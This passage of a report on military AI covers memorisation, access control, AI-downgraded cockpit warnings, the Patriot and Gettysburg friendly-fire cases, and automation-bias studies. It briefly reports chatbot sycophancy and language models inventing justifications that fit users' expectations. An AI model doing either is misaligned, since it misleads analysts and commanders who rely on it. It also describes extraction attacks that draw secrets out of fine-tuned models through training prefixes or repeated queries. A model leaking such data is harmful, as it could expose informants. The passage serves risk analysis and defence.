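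*CTIGuardian* (2025) is closer to military use. It tested two models fine-tuned on reports of cyberattacks by giving them the beginnings of training records and checking whether the continuations contained the sensitive details.

| Type of detail | Leaked by first model | Leaked by second model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet (IP) addresses | 13.5% | 12.2% |
| Email addresses | 13.6% | 12.9% |
| Domain names | 15.5% | 21.9% |
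| Port numbers | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| Software versions | 19.4% | 20.4% |

Some of these matches may be lucky guesses. Port 80, which ordinary web traffic uses, appears in so many records that a model could name it without remembering any particular one. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends testing models on similar text that was not in their training data, because capable models sometimes reproduce such text as often as text they were trained on. Guessing is less likely to explain the figures for internet and email addresses, which few people could guess.

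*Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) reports a higher figure, but the same doubt applies. Researchers trained a small model further on biological data, then gave it 1,024 training questions with the first eight tokens of each answer. The model produced the next 16 tokens exactly in 42.4 percent of cases. Descriptions of enzymes follow fixed patterns, so it may have worked out some of those tokens rather than remembered them. Many military reports follow fixed patterns too, and an enemy who receives a correct map reference gains the same advantage whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

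These tests all try to draw out training text, which ordinary users do not do. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared the two situations using three models whose complete training data is public. When the researchers gave the models the beginnings of training documents, between 14 and 52 of every 10,000 outputs were copied passages of at least 50 tokens. When they used ordinary sentences as prompts, 3 or fewer were.

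A rate of 3 in 10,000 is reassuring for a single conversation, but in a large organisation, a system that gave 100,000 answers a day would copy a long passage about 30 times a day. The rate for a military model could be different, and many copied passages might be harmless. When Barmina and colleagues gave the models no prompt, or just one common word, most of the copied text was standard material such as software licences and templates.

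Someone who wants a secret can also keep asking. If a model reveals the informant's name in 1 percent of attempts, someone who tries 300 times has about a 95 percent chance of getting it. A developer who asked only once would almost certainly conclude that the name was safe. Limiting repeated questions and having security staff read the logs would make such an attack harder.

### One model for people with different clearances

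*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) sets out a strict rule for fine-tuned models. If A(d) is the group of people who may read document d, the group who may use a model trained on documents d₁ to dₙ is

A(model) = A(d₁) ∩ A(d₂) ∩ … ∩ A(dₙ)

The symbol ∩ means the people who belong to both groups. Only people allowed to read every training document may use the model, so adding a document can only shrink the group or leave it unchanged. Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 officers and ten collections of documents, each open to a different 80 percent of them. If those permissions are independent, about 107 officers may read all ten, since 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107. In reality permissions overlap, so the number would probably be higher, but many officers would still lose access to the model because it was trained on a collection they may not read and never wanted to ask about.

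A document that draws on several classified sources normally takes the highest marking among them. If the same rule applies to a model's weights, one Top Secret report among a million unclassified training documents makes the whole model Top Secret. To get a lower marking, developers would have to show that no sequence of questions could draw out the report's contents.

Soldiers in the field mostly work on Secret or unclassified systems, so they could not use the model with the best information. If it were on a platoon's laptop, the enemy could also capture the weights and question the model for months. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). This avoids the risk of capture, though the company's stated reason is to keep the models out of autonomous weapons. However, a platoon cannot use a cloud-only model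 when its radios are jammed.

### Harmless facts that reveal a secret together

Several records can together reveal a secret that none of them contains, a problem security officers call aggregation. Suppose one report shows extra fuel going to a depot, another shows engineers measuring a bridge, and a third shows that a tank battalion's leave is cancelled from 10 June. Someone who reads all three can guess where and roughly when an attack will start.

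In January 2018 journalists and researchers noticed that a public map from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases in countries such as Afghanistan and Syria, because soldiers had recorded their runs around them. Few of these runs would have interested an enemy on their own, but the outlines became visible when the map combined thousands of them.

Access checks don't solve this problem, because the user has permission to read each document. Nobody can review all the combinations either, since a collection of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Aggregation was slow when people did it by hand from paper files, but a chatbot connected to hundreds of databases can do it in answer to one question. This is the chatbot's main benefit to a staff officer who needs the whole picture, but it would also help a spy with a stolen account.

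### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each level | Users of the Secret model cannot draw out Top Secret training data | Developers have to train, test and update several models |
| Separate added weights for each compartment | The software loads only what the user may use | Training is expensive, and combinations need testing |
| Retrieval with access checks | The secret documents stay out of the weights | It works only if markings and permissions are right |
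| Retraining without a withdrawn record | The new weights owe nothing to the record | Each withdrawal requires computing time and new tests |
| Further training to suppress a record | It is cheaper than starting again | The record may still be recoverable |

Separate models are practical for three or four levels, but ten compartments create 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of permissions, far too many for a full model each. Developers can instead keep one general model and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for each compartment. That requires only ten adapters, but the software may have to combine them in any of the 1,024 ways, and two adapters that work well alone may give bad answers together. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the large amount of training this approach requires and proposes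 a method that needs no extra training.

Adapters also make it easier to withdraw a record. *Permit* (2026) cites one such design, AdapterSwap, which Fleshman and Van Durme presented in 2024. If an informant asks to be removed from the system, developers retrain only the adapter trained on his reports. This fails if somebody copied his name into a report in another compartment.

Training a model on other material does not reliably make it forget earlier data. Barmina and colleagues studied a model that its developers had trained on another 30 billion tokens, mostly Danish. The extra training only modestly reduced how often the model copied long passages from the original English data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares four remedies for leaks of personal data. Methods applied after fine-tuning generally gave the most consistent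 balance between privacy and usefulness. Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, sometimes reduced leaks more, but its results were unstable and could make the model less useful.

A partial reduction in risk is hardly enough when an informant's life is at stake, so retrieval is the safer choice for records like his. Emily Harding, a CSIS researcher and former CIA analyst, told German that the choice was "kind of a Catch-22", because a model trained on enough data to be useful holds too much sensitive information. Retrieval avoids much of that dilemma, but a model that can search only one compartment will miss a report in another that contradicts what it found.

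Access checks also rely on correct markings, and the Pentagon's are often wrong. In an August 2026 notice to industry, officials described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that within six months of an October memo, the department will test ACME, an Air Force system that uses AI to help mark information. If the test succeeds, ACME could become the department's single reference for original decisions about what is secret.

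AI could plausibly do better than tired officials with old software, but ACME has no public error rates. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), a civilian study, found that a model fine-tuned to label sensitive documents beat the commercial models tested by 15 to 20 percentage points. The researchers developed the winning model themselves, and their categories are not military markings. Even a 1 percent error rate would mismark 1.4 million pages of the Pentagon's backlog.

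### Top Secret warnings in the cockpit

Air Force Special Operations Command has used AI to lower the classification of intelligence during combat. On the first day of the war with Iran, the command realised that its MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft were at risk. National intelligence agencies had Top Secret information about the threats, but crews needed a version they could receive at the Secret level. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told the Senate in May 2026 that people would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to get the information to crews. Seck reports that a small team used AI "bots" to convert it and send it to cockpits in two to three seconds.

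A Reaper cruises at about 370 kilometres an hour, so it flies roughly 120 to 185 kilometres if a warning takes 20 to 30 minutes, but only about 300 metres if it takes three seconds. With the longer wait, the aircraft could enter the range of a missile battery and be shot down before the warning arrived.

Conley claimed that the tool saved many aircraft over 60 days, but he did not give the data behind that claim. The public account includes no error rate for the software or for the people it replaced. By the time of his testimony, hostile fire had brought down two crewed US aircraft over Iran, an F-15E and an A-10. That low number is consistent with his claim, but also with weak Iranian air defences.

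An invented message shows what can go wrong in the conversion.

| Version | Text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret original | The battery's deputy commander said by phone that two launchers will stay at the old quarry until 05:00 | The crew may not receive it |
| Good Secret version | Two missile launchers at the old quarry until 05:00 | The crew flies around the quarry |
| Too much left in | Two missile launchers at the old quarry until 05:00, according to the deputy commander | If the message leaks, the enemy learns whose phone is unsafe |
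| Too much removed | Air defences are active in the province | The crew cannot tell which route to avoid |

A model can learn both errors from its training examples. *Contextual Candour* (2026) describes a common method that trains a model on examples containing either the full answer or a refusal. The model then tends to reveal everything or nothing, but the crew needs something in between. It is unclear which method Conley's team used.

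Even a tool that makes some of these errors could be much safer than a slow process. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 300 of every 1,000 warnings arrive too late when people convert them. If the software delivers all 1,000 on time but removes the location from 20, crews lose 20 useful warnings instead of 300. But suppose the software also leaves a clue to the source in one message, the enemy finds it, and the deputy commander stops using his phone. If his calls would have produced 50 warnings over the next month, crews lose more warnings because of that one message than because of the 20 over-edited ones.

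A good Secret version can also expose a source if crews act on it too consistently. An enemy may notice that aircraft change course soon after every call from the same phone. In the Second World War, the Allies sometimes sent a reconnaissance plane over a convoy they had found by breaking enemy codes, so that the convoy's crews would blame the plane for the attack that followed. Software that sends warnings in two seconds leaves little time to arrange such a cover story.

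Conley said that people were only "on the loop", but the command could still measure the errors, and perhaps already does, by having analysts compare a random sample of messages with the originals the next day. This wouldn't slow anything down. The Air Force also wants to extend this kind of automation. Its AI strategy prioritizes automated security across several levels so that troops keep access to critical information, according to *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026).

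### Test results that outsiders cannot see

Outside researchers can test the public versions of commercial models, but the military versions may behave differently. Documents the Pentagon released in the lawsuit mention OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the final contract contains this phrase. The section on testing, evaluation and refinement is entirely blacked out in a later amendment for classified networks.

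Public test results would be a poor guide to a military version of a model even if it differed from the public version only in what it refuses to answer. In WARBENCH, all three commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict. A military version might answer them, and researchers would have no public scores for judging its answers.

Comparisons between military models are also limited. Vincent reports that Michael told reporters Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. Users can judge speed and convenience, but their opinions are weak evidence of accuracy because they often cannot tell that a fluent answer is wrong. Even a test of 500 questions would often fail to distinguish a model that is right 92 percent of the time from one that is right 90 percent.

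In a July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) asked what internal tests his department uses to compare the accuracy of different companies' models, and how it validates targeting information that AI produces. She complained that the department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details of its testing and had cited only the number of users as evidence of success. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the months of testing before ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's unclassified site were security testing. Security tests don't show whether a model gives good advice about, for example, a river crossing.

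Armies have good reason to keep some results secret. If an army publishes that its recognition software misses tanks under a certain kind of netting, the enemy will buy more of that netting. Regular updates would help an enemy even more. Russian jamming crews would have learned within weeks that their new methods were working if they had seen monthly hit rates for the Excalibur shell. Secret test questions are also better for measuring a language model, because they cannot end up in its training data.

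The argument for keeping test results secret is strongest for results broken down by weather, terrain and type of target. It is much weaker for a statement that a tool met its required standard on 2,000 unseen, independently graded cases from another theatre, because an enemy would learn little from it about how to hide from the tool. Cleared testers outside the programme could also run the same hidden questions on every company's model and publish only the ranking. OpenAI says its own cleared engineers and safety researchers will take part in its classified work. This should help to find faults, but they work for the company whose product is being tested.

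### Sharing with allies

Countries, like people, can safely be given a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to see the data it was trained on. If the United States trains a model on records that it does not share with Poland, it cannot safely give that model to a Polish battalion, even one fighting beside an American battalion. The two units may then get different answers about the same road. Over-classification makes this worse. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that it can keep information from organisations that need it, including in coalitions, where sharing is "critical to coordination".

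Wallin also warned that faster sharing could help an enemy who cannot break into American systems but can break into an ally's. A wrongly marked record could then be exposed in several countries before anyone noticed. The United States could limit this risk by keeping its data to itself, as Ukraine does in Avengers Labs, and letting allies test an American model on their own hidden cases. A Polish officer would know how often the model was right about roads in Poland without seeing the American records it was built on.

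## How errors and misplaced trust put soldiers at risk

A wrong output causes harm only when someone acts on it or fails to act because of it. Several people usually have a chance to notice the mistake first, but only if they can see or hear some sign of it on the screen, over the radio or around them. Official investigations describe in detail how troops have fired on their own side after trusting a machine's identification. The accounts below of a missed ambush, a wrong jammer setting and a badly ranked casualty are hypothetical, inferred from how the tools work.

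### From the screen to the soldier

A prediction tool that colours roads on a map by risk might show the road to a village as green only because the nearest unit's radio broke two weeks ago and no reports have come in. If a commander then sent a convoy down that road without an escort, this would be an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no prompt. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, US Army research psychologist Michael Hay distinguishes this from an error of commission, in which people follow a prompt despite signs that it is wrong.

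Before the convoy leaves, a duty officer could catch the mistake by checking the date of the last report from the road, or a drone crew could catch it by flying along the route. After that, the last chance may come when a driver notices that the market is empty on market day, and by then the trucks may already be within range of enemy fire.

The harm from a missed ambush depends on how the force has changed its habits. Suppose a force faces 100 ambushes a year and used to escort half its convoys, chosen without any forecast, so that about 50 ambushes hit unescorted convoys. If it now escorts only the convoys that the tool flags, and the tool catches 90 percent of ambushes, that number falls to 10. If the enemy then changes its methods and the tool catches only 40 percent, 60 ambushes hit unescorted convoys, more than before the force had the tool.

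A jammer protects a vehicle by drowning out the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so it has to transmit on the frequencies the drone uses. A soldier who asks a chatbot for the settings might get a tidy list of frequency bands with a citation to a forum thread. The panel shows that the jammer is transmitting, but not whether the enemy uses those bands. If no drone comes, the soldier may conclude that the settings work.

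The date and place of the cited post could reveal the error, or an electronic-warfare specialist could spot it. A better check is to fly a drone of a similar type at the jammer before leaving. Without a check, if 40 vehicles take their settings from the same wrong answer, all 40 are exposed to the same drone, whereas 40 operators working by hand would probably make different mistakes.

A medic with three wounded soldiers and one place on a helicopter might use an app like APPRAISE-HRI. If one of them is a fit 20-year-old who is bleeding internally but whose blood pressure has not yet fallen, the app may rate him as low risk. The medic could catch the error by examining his abdomen, noticing that his skin is cold and pale, or repeating the readings ten minutes later. But if the helicopter has already left with someone else, the next chance to treat him may be hours away.

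That safeguard requires a medic to make the final choice. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes DARPA's In the Moment programme as a way to help human decision-makers in medical emergencies. But the DARPA request it quotes is for algorithms that can take over "human-off-the-loop" decisions in fields such as combat triage.

Targeting software can label a friendly vehicle "enemy vehicle" with a high score, and each new image gives it another chance to make that mistake. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right about 95 percent of single images and has to inspect an item in 30 of them. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 percent. Errors on the same truck tend to occur together,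 so the real figure would be lower, but a friendly truck that drives past cameras all day still runs a much higher risk of being misidentified than 5 percent.

An operator could check the reported positions of friendly units, call the neighbouring unit, or wait for a second sensor. In March 2003 a Patriot missile crew in Kuwait didn't have enough equipment to do the first two and had learned not to wait for a second sensor.

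### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its radar follows an object, its computer classifies the object by how it flies, and the crew sees a symbol for that classification. The system also sends out a friend-or-foe signal that equipment on friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises how a Patriot battery shot down a British jet on the night of 22 March. The Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun descending to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the friend-or-foe signal, got no reply and fired in self-defence. Their missile killed both men in the jet.

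The British inquiry identified several points at which someone or something could have prevented the shootdown.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Encrypted friend-or-foe reply | The Tornado's equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault, without warning its crew |
| Unencrypted friend-or-foe reply | The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes |
| Classification by flight path | The criteria covered many missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them |
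| A wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through another battery |
| Waiting | The computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed, but the crew had learned to engage early |

The Tornado's crew could have followed a procedure for returning without a working friend-or-foe system if they had known about the fault. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended checking the signal after every take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

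The Ministry of Defence said the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals. For example, the longer one may start when the track first appeared and the shorter one when it was classified as a missile. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

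On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The military took more than 20 months to release its report and disciplined nobody, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

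The system also did the job the Army had bought it for. A review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. None caused damage or deaths. US batteries engaged 11 targets in all, so the two friendly jets made up 18 percent of them. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period, or about one mistaken shootdown for every 20,000 sorties. An officer deciding whether to believe the next alarm needs the 18 percent figure, while the rate per sortie is closer to the risk a pilot ran on each flight.

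The number of friendly flights helps to explain the failure. They outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, according to the Defense Science Board, so even a very small chance of error on each flight was likely to produce a shootdown eventually. The system was designed for heavy missile attacks and ran largely automatically, and training had taught its crews to trust the software.

Hawley traces the crews' trust back many years. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and warnings about it did not reach the crews' training. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. When Hawley's team later watched a test of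 improved software, they still saw friendly-fire incidents, as well as the kinds of lost tracks and broken network links that had led to the 2003 incidents.

The Patriot shootdowns are poor evidence of how often a modern recognition model will mistake a friend for an enemy. Engineers wrote Patriot's criteria; the system did not learn them from data. British investigators could therefore examine the criteria, see that they were too broad and recommend narrower ones, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. Patriot crews were also operating a weapon under time pressure, whereas a staff that reads a chatbot's plan usually has minutes or hours.

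They are much better evidence about how people use and oversee such a model. Hawley notes that the Army assumed operators would compensate for the computer's known errors but never tested whether they could. A force that relies on an officer to catch a language model's mistakes is making the same assumption. The officer's job may be harder, because the model's developers may not know its weak points either.

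### USS Gettysburg

More than 20 years later, the US Navy had a similar accident. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The Navy's investigation was one of four into mishaps on the same deployment, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

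The crew of USS Gettysburg mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's friend-or-foe system and its data link with other ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks. The sailors on watch did not know the friend-or-foe system was down, and they believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Investigators blamed the "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

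A missing friendly label is a reason to suspect a jet only if the ship's identification equipment is working, because when it fails, every friendly jet lacks the label. A display that marked the identification system as unavailable would have shown the crew that they could not rely on missing labels. Air Force Times also reports that almost five minutes passed after the first report of the engagement without the officer on watch ordering a ceasefire, although a voice on the radio had called "Stop shooting at us".

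Despite the faults, the investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and the Navy removed him from command. The War Zone reports that the friend-or-foe problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in the ships' combat system.

Friendly fire has continued during the war with Iran. Kuwaiti forces shot down a US jet early in the war, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026). On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 had to eject because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to a preliminary investigation reported in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). It is unclear whether a decision aid contributed to either incident.

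### Experiments on accepting and rejecting advice

Accident investigators know how a case ended, so they can easily see too much trust in a decision that turned out badly. Experimenters can instead give many people the same advice, some of it wrong, and count how often people follow it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it was enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its opinions were random.

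| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Right before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot disagreed in half of the trials, and participants almost never changed their answer when it agreed, so accuracy over all trials in the first experiment fell from 72 percent to about 63 percent. This drop is smaller than the table suggests, but still large given that the advice contained no information. The participants were not soldiers. They also received no feedback, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. Someone who uses a tool every day and learns how its advice turns out might do better. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures and recommend repeating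 the work with military and police personnel.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or fully hidden aircraft belonged to their own side. They then received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Whether the suggestion was right or wrong was random.

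People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after the AI's suggestion in 20 percent of cases. The rate was 25 percent among those with some background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners distrusting AI, people with a little knowledge trusting it too much, and experienced people judging it more accurately.

The curve fits that explanation but does not prove it, because participants could have switched to either a right or a wrong answer. About half of the suggestions must have matched the participant's first answer, so people probably switched considerably more often when the AI disagreed. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, hardly better than guessing. For people that unsure of themselves, refusing good advice would have been as harmful as accepting bad advice.

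Some people reject a machine's advice because the question is a moral one. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, compared a robot adviser with a human one in military moral dilemmas. Participants who had the robot often doubted that it understood right and wrong. One wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and another called it useful for intelligence but not for advice. Nobody in the robot group described following it blindly. But this evidence comes from participants' written explanations, and people may be more influenced by advice than they realise or admit.

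There is still little research on soldiers under realistic stress. Hay writes that the full effect of automation bias on Army units in combat is unknown, and wants the Army to test it at its combat training centres, for example by comparing sleep-deprived units with rested ones. The Air Force's DASH trials tested planning software with serving battle managers, but the published figures cover speed and the validity of plans. A future trial could mix some bad plans in with the good ones and count how many of the bad ones the officers approve.

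### What shapes reliance

Time pressure is the most obvious influence on whether people check an AI's answer, since checking takes time. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched to the AI's answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the increase cannot be attributed to time pressure alone.

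Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised switching by about 1.7 points. The effect is small, but a one-line description is less persuasive than a commander's assurance or months of good results. People's confidence in their own answers seems to matter more. In Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had initially rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who switched. A tired officer looking at a blurred image at night is likely to be nearer the lower figure.

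The wording of a probability can affect whether an officer checks it. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same warning signs. The second version prompts an officer to ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble the present one. These questions matter because nine out of ten cases in another province would be much weaker evidence than the first version suggests.

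A language model's mistakes can be hard to notice because its false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a model that was given a riddle in which a surgeon "who is the boy's father" refuses to operate on his son. When asked how the surgeon was related to the boy, the model's answer was that she was his mother. That is the answer to the usual version of the riddle, which presumably appeared many times in the model's training data. Newer models may well pass this test, but a patrol report that matches a familiar type of attack except for one detail could still cause the same kind of error.

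According to research cited by Probasco and colleagues, language models sometimes invent justifications that fit the user's expectations but do not reflect how the model reached its answer, and these can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. A humanlike manner made little difference in Holbrook and colleagues' second experiment, where participants deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9 percent of disagreements and to a machine that showed its assessment in a plain text box in 65.1 percent. Making a tool look less human is therefore unlikely to reduce excessive trust by much.

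Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, has raised this concern about intelligence analysis, where analysts need someone to challenge their conclusions. Suppose an analyst is 60 percent sure that a convoy is carrying missiles, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If an independent tool agrees in 90 percent of cases when the analyst is right and 30 percent when the analyst is wrong, its agreement triples the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent. If a chatbot agrees in 95 percent of cases when the analyst is right and 85 percent when the analyst is wrong, its agreement should raise the probability only to 63 percent.

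An analyst can't tell from a "yes" alone whether the AI's agreement is based on the evidence. In a study by Holbrook and colleagues, participants' confidence rose by an average of 16 points out of 100 when a robot that responded at random agreed with them. An analyst can reduce the problem by asking "What might this convoy be carrying?" instead of "Is this convoy carrying missiles?", and by leaving their own view out of the question.

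Training that includes a tool's failures can correct both too much trust and too little. The Tornado inquiry found that Patriot crews had trained to recognise missile threats in general, but not to identify false alarms. Soldiers who meet a tool's typical mistakes in exercises have some basis for deciding when to doubt it. But Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier work in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after seeing it fail. A commander who has responded to six false ambush warnings in a row may ignore the seventh, even if the tool is performing as its developers promised.

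Hay adds that career concerns can encourage officers to rely on the software. An officer who overrules it and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows it can claim to have used the best tool available.

### What a reviewer catches

The number of wrong recommendations that get past a human reviewer is

number of recommendations × share wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

In a hypothetical example, a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the errors misses 40, while a hurried reviewer who catches 20 percent misses 80. A reviewer who checks the recommendations against the same outdated database that produced the errors may catch none, as seems to have happened with the school in Minab.

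A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers can catch different errors. If there are 100 errors and each reviewer independently catches 60 percent, 16 get past both. If half of the errors come from an outdated record that both reviewers consult, those 50 get past both, as do 8 of the other 50, for a total of 58.

These totals mean little without the number of errors that the staff would make unaided.

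| Way of working | Wrong decisions if the staff alone err 15% of the time | Wrong decisions if the staff alone err 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff without the tool | 150 | 50 |
| Tool, with no errors caught | 100 | 100 |
| Tool and hurried reviewer | 80 | 80 |
| Tool and careful reviewer | 40 | 40 |

The staff that errs 15 percent of the time makes fewer errors with the tool even if nobody checks its output. The better staff benefits only if its reviewer catches more than half of the tool's errors. In general, if the tool's error rate is e and the staff's own is u, the tool reduces errors only when the reviewer catches a share of its errors greater than 1 − u/e. The same software could therefore reduce errors at a tired, undermanned headquarters but increase them at an experienced one.

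The table assumes that reviewers never reject good advice and always replace bad advice with the right decision. Suppose the careful reviewer also rejects a fifth of the 900 correct recommendations, and the staff's replacements are wrong 15 percent of the time. The 180 needless rejections add 27 errors, and the 60 justified ones add 9. The total rises from 40 to 76, which removes most of the benefit of careful checking.

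The calculation also gives all errors equal weight. A tool that makes fewer mistakes overall could still make more of the kind that kills soldiers, such as leaving out a minefield. A force would need to count those errors separately.

People also make fatal errors when no machine has misidentified a target. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British parliament's Select Committee on Public Accounts lists two from the same month as the Tornado shootdown. On 25 March 2003 a British tank fired on another outside Basra, killing two soldiers. Three days later a US A-10 attack aircraft killed one British soldier and wounded four. On 23 March another A-10 had fired on US Marines in Nasiriyah. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004), investigators blamed poor communications and a battle plan that had changed during the fighting, among other factors.

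Better information about friendly positions might have prevented some of these deaths. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reported that after the war the US Army was speeding up work on Blue Force Tracking, a system for tracking its own units. A full comparison would also have to count any aircraft that AI has saved, and one US general claims it has saved some. Avoided losses are harder to count because investigators document shootdowns in great detail but rarely examine a convoy that arrives safely after taking a safer road.

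### When the tool goes offline

A force that relies on a tool may lose the ability to work without it. According to an Army briefing on the Patriot shootdowns, quoted by Government Executive, officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking aircraft had "atrophied". The briefing attributes this to narrow training rather than automation, but a planning staff that rarely writes plans without AI is likely to lose practice in much the same way.

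Hay cites early studies in which people who relied heavily on AI put less mental effort into solving problems. He also describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated prompts. These crews followed wrong prompts more often than crews with paper checklists, and talked less with one another before deciding. A headquarters that stops discussing its plans could lose a habit it needs when its AI system stops working.

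Suppose that after two years with the tool, the staff in the example makes errors in 25 percent of the decisions it handles by hand, up from 15 percent. If the tool is available for 900 of every 1,000 decisions and a hurried reviewer checks its output, the staff makes 72 errors with the tool and 25 without it. The total is 97, compared with 87 if the staff had kept its skills. The average hardly changes, so a commander might see little cause for concern in the yearly figures. But an enemy is most likely to jam the network during an attack, and the staff would then get 25 of every 100 decisions wrong instead of 15.

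Officers who lose skills also become worse at checking a tool that is working normally. An officer who no longer knows how long a tank company takes to refuel will not notice an impossible timing in a plan. If officers then catch 20 percent of errors instead of 60 percent, 80 of every 100 errors get through instead of 40, even though the software has not changed.

Hay recommends that units practise without AI, much as they practise with a map and compass in case GPS fails. Exercises are a good place for this because a mistake there only wastes time. They could also include a tool that stays online but gives wrong answers. This is harder to deal with than a blank screen because nobody has told the staff to start working by hand.

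## Who must check the advice, and who answers for it

Several people can catch a mistake in AI advice before it reaches a commander. A curator can refuse an unreliable record, a tester can limit where troops use the tool, and an operator can verify the answer. Armed forces often answer doubts about the advice by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, but that person is the last who could catch a mistake and often has the least time. After a failure, an investigator can find the cause before it does more harm.

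### What each check requires

| Person | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curator, who approves sources | Where each record came from and when someone last checked it | Before the record goes in, and again when it expires | To refuse or remove a record |
| Tester, who sets limits of use | Results on unseen cases from the place where troops will use the tool | Before release and after each change of model | To forbid use outside the tested conditions |
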